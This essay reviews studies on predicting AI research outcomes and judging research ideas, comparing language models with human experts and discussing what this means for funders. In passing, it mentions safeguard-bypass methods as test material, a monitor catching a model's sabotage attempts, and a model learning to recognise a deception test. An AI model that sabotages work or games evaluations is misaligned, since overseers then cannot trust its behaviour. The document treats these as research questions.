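*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this kind built from conference papers. Each question described two competing ideas from the same paper, such as two methods for bypassing a model's safeguards. The better idea was the one that won on more benchmarks. Language models wrote the descriptions, leaving out the results, and students checked the descriptions against the papers. The final set had 1,585 pairs for testing and 6,000 older pairs for training.

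OpenAI's GPT-4.1 initially got about half of the test pairs right. Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on the older pairs and gave it a tool that found and summarised earlier papers, and its accuracy rose to 77 percent. They asked about each pair twice, swapping the order of the ideas, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. Random answers would have scored about 25 percent, so the original model may have been better at this task than its score suggests.

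For comparison, 25 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, judged 45 of the pairs. Five people covered each of five topics, and 68 percent of the 25 had published on their topic. The majority view was right on 22 pairs (48.9 percent) and the fine-tuned model on 29 (64.4 percent). If the two sets of answers are treated as independent, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in six. The larger test leaves little doubt that the model had skill, but 45 pairs are too few to show how far ahead of the experts it was.

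Wen and colleagues also checked whether the model relied on superficial cues. Its accuracy depended little on which idea was newer, and adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not mislead it. It slightly favoured longer descriptions. The researchers then used a language model to generate many other possible cues, such as more advanced mathematics, and tested 289 of them. On average, accuracy was 81 percent when the cue pointed to the winner and 69 percent when it pointed to the loser. The model may have relied somewhat on such cues, or pairs with misleading cues may be harder to judge.

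The last test used unpublished ideas, which the model could not have read about. In an earlier study, researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea. The model predicted whether each idea would beat an existing method and was right in 21 of 33 cases (63.6 percent). Random guessing would do at least as well about 8 percent of the time, so this is encouraging but fairly weak evidence.

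### What an expert score near 50 percent means

As a group, the experts did no better than chance on these 45 pairs. Their true accuracy could plausibly be from 35 to 63 percent, so they may have had some skill. But they seem to have had little knowledge in common. Each expert agreed with the majority of their group 75 percent of the time, but five people tossing coins would agree with their majority 69 percent of the time, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority.

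Wen and colleagues also report a score of 60 percent for the best expert on each topic. They chose these experts using the same answers that produced the score, which favours lucky guessers. With nine pairs per topic, the best of five people guessing at random would average about 69 percent. The 60 percent is therefore no evidence that any of the experts had unusual judgment.

Even if the experts' true accuracy was 50 percent, they might still be good at judging research. Every idea in the test had appeared in a paper, either as a new method or as something to compare it with, so an expert whose main skill is rejecting hopeless ideas had no chance to show it. The experts also had only a written summary, while a research lead can often run a small trial before deciding.

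The result still suggests that someone who has published on a topic may be unable to predict which of two respectable methods will perform better. A funder that relies on such a person's quick opinion may learn very little from it.

### How narrow the skill can be

A small model can do well at this if it is trained for the task. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, which rank methods by benchmark score. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, and it got 77.1 percent of the test pairs right. GPT-5, which is far more capable in general but did not have this training, got 61.1 percent. Random answers would again have scored about 25 percent. The small model was right on 71 percent of the pairs with the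 closest scores and about 85 percent of the others.

Rewording the winning idea made little difference, and the trained models usually gave the same answer when the two ideas swapped places. But most versions favoured newer ideas among the pairs with the largest gaps in score, which may be partly reasonable because newer methods are often better.

The small model's advantage disappeared outside language tasks. On 705 pairs from fields such as speech synthesis and chemistry, it scored 45.7 percent and GPT-5 scored 46.0 percent. Another version scored 67.5 percent on the test set from Wen and colleagues, so some of the skill carried over to new questions. Reviewers at the Novo Nordisk Foundation likewise predicted results only in subjects they knew well.

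By October 2026 general models could do a related task without special training. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked five of them how 269 proposed changes would affect scores on eight machine learning tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It predicted the direction of the change correctly 82 percent of the time, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in outcomes (R² = 0.49). If predictions and outcomes follow a bell curve, the idea it ranks highest will on average achieve

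√0.49 = 70 percent

of the gain from the best available idea, with both gains measured from the average idea. But its R² ranged from 0.94 for detecting toxic comments to 0.39 for identifying dog breeds. No people took this test.

Bansal and colleagues criticise the models for underestimating large changes, but this may not be a fault in Claude's case. An uncertain forecaster should keep predictions close to the average. For each extra unit of actual change, an ideal forecaster with an R² of 0.49 would predict only 0.49 units more, and Claude predicted 0.61 more. We should likewise expect a selector with good but imperfect judgment to underestimate the biggest successes.

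People did better in *ArchitectureIQ* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2026). Ten machine learning researchers predicted which of three ways of training a model would work best on artificial data. They averaged 51 percent on 50 questions, where guessing would give 33 percent. The best researcher scored 66 percent, and leading language models scored about 76 percent on a larger set of 500 questions. On questions where only the network's design differed, the best human score was 65 percent, compared with 58 to 61 percent for the leading language models.

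Ren and colleagues also tried simple rules. One, a four-level decision tree based largely on how fast each recipe adjusts the model, scored 62 percent. The average researcher would probably have scored lower. The test was too short to identify an outstanding individual. If all ten researchers had a true accuracy of 51 percent, at least one would still score 66 percent or more about one time in five.

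### Matching what researchers did next

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on coming up with ideas, the step before comparing them. The researchers gave six models access to the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of AI research. The models wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with the papers people published in those areas in 2026.

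The comparison measured overlap in the earlier work that proposals and papers cited, and in the ideas themselves. A language model judged whether a proposal shared a paper's problem, motivation, approach and research plan, and rarer kinds of match counted for more. The human baseline was how closely the 2026 papers matched one another. The models' proposals reached about 26 percent of that baseline on cited literature and 18 percent on ideas. They often addressed the same problems as the papers but rarely took the same approaches. Generating up to 17 times as many proposals did not close the gap.

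Eleven reviewers then assessed 96 proposals and 96 of the human papers without being told which were which. The table gives average scores out of 100.

| | Human papers | AI proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | 49 | 39 |
| Expected success | 71 | 50 |
| Feasibility | 75 | 64 |
| Contribution | 54 | 45 |
| Presentation | 63 | 58 |
| Reviews that guessed "AI-generated" | 39% | 86% |

The reviewers usually recognised the AI proposals, so some of the gap may reflect prejudice against AI writing. They were much more doubtful about whether these proposals would work than about how well they were presented.

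Zhong and colleagues treat a low match with human research as a lack of taste. This is somewhat reasonable, because researchers spend months on the ideas they publish. Reviewers also expected less success from AI proposals that matched no human paper (47) than from those that matched one (54). But the match measures conformity as well as taste, because researchers follow fashions and funding. They also read each other's new work during the year, which the models could not do.

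Llama 4 Scout, an older model from Meta, matched the most human ideas but received the lowest overall rating, 23. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of the models that matched the fewest, received the highest, 47. This may be because vague proposals are easier to match than precise ones.

A donor has another reason not to reward conformity. If Tom funds exactly what the field would have done next anyway, he will do very well on this kind of test but have almost no counterfactual impact.

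### Judging alignment proposals

Few of these tests included many questions about alignment. Wen and colleagues' comparison with experts had at most 12 pairs on alignment, which was one of its five topics. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is a larger test on safety research, though it measures agreement between researchers, not whether the research worked. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience rated 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four of them rated each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing it in pairs.

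Before the discussions, researchers from different pairs agreed on the better of two proposals 53 percent of the time, barely more than chance. Afterwards, they agreed 49 percent of the time. Agreement reached 68 percent only when a researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion, a figure based on 65 comparisons.

To make a benchmark for AI models, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers agreed with these verdicts about 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60 percent, and most other models were close to chance. The 77 percent covers only clear cases, so it doesn't measure the accuracy of safety researchers in general.

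The original 53 percent does limit how accurate they can have been. When two researchers disagree about which proposal is better, at most one of them can be right. Their average accuracy therefore cannot exceed

0.53 + 0.47/2 = 76.5 percent.

If they were equally accurate and made independent errors, it would be about 62 percent. Shared errors would lower it. Proposals written by people might differ more in quality and be easier to rank.

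Recordings of the discussions suggest why people disagreed. In 23 percent of cases they had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. In 21 percent they weighted importance, tractability and novelty differently, and in 17 percent one of them had misread the proposal.

Experiments can settle many of the factual disagreements. Before a team tests a monitor, for example, selectors could state the chance that it will catch at least 80 percent of a model's attempts at sabotage. A funder that pays for many such experiments could easily collect these predictions, including from people who opposed the grant.

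### From predicting results to choosing years of work

Predicting results is only part of research taste, which Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) define in *TasteVal* as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. They gave 24 experts and 20 models fixed problems in AI development, so their test doesn't measure the ability to pick problems. An AI coder carried out the experiments that the experts and models asked for. To reach a given score, the best expert on each problem needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

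There is a decent case that skill at this level carries over to choosing an agenda, which is partly a series of bets on experiments. Suppose an agenda succeeds only if its leader chooses the better of two approaches four times in a row. A leader who is right 60 percent of the time will succeed 13 percent of the time, twice as often as one who guesses. Prediction has also improved choices in practice. In *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026), an AI research agent used predictions to decide which of its candidate solutions to run on a fixed budget. Its average score rose from 0.684 to 0.711, and to 0.729 when it could also run small pilot experiments. The disagreements about safety proposals also suggest that the skill carries over, since nearly a quarter were about the sort of facts that prediction tests cover.

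However, in all of the prediction tests somebody else had already decided what counted as success, whereas someone choosing an agenda has to decide what would count as progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of their problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, although the drop was not statistically significant with so few problems. In alignment, a benchmark can also be misleading, because one method for reducing deception may score better than another by teaching a model to recognise the test.

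A good forecaster may also choose badly among small experiments. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six models proposed 415 experiments based on recent papers, usually in groups of five. The models forecast whether each experiment would reach a set threshold and ranked the experiments in each group. Their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.192, better than the 0.240 from using the base rate. The experiment a model ranked first was the one AI auditors valued most in 38 percent of the groups, compared with 20 percent for a random pick. But picking the experiment the model had listed first when proposing them worked about as well as using its ranking.

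The models tended to rank obvious experiments highly, and their first choices reached the threshold more often than their last choices. Kanke had no human judgments of value for comparison, so the auditors may have favored the same kinds of experiments as the models.

Mule and colleagues trained a small model on about 10,600 examples, and it beat GPT-5 at predicting leaderboard results. But a model or a person could learn which methods tend to win without learning which problems matter, so this result is hardly a reason to let the model choose a research agenda.

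The case that skill at predicting experiments carries over to choosing research is therefore much stronger for research leads, who choose many experiments to reach goals they have already set, than for grantmakers, who choose between agendas. A grantmaker who predicts experiments badly in the area they fund may also be basing grants on wrong factual assumptions. A high score would be weaker evidence of good grantmaking because people with opposite views on alignment could score equally well, as they could on short-term forecasts.

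Kanke suggests giving AI agents and human researchers a fixed budget to divide among their own proposed experiments, and letting them revise the split after the first results. This would test their choices as well as their forecasts, though someone would still have to judge how valuable the experiments were.
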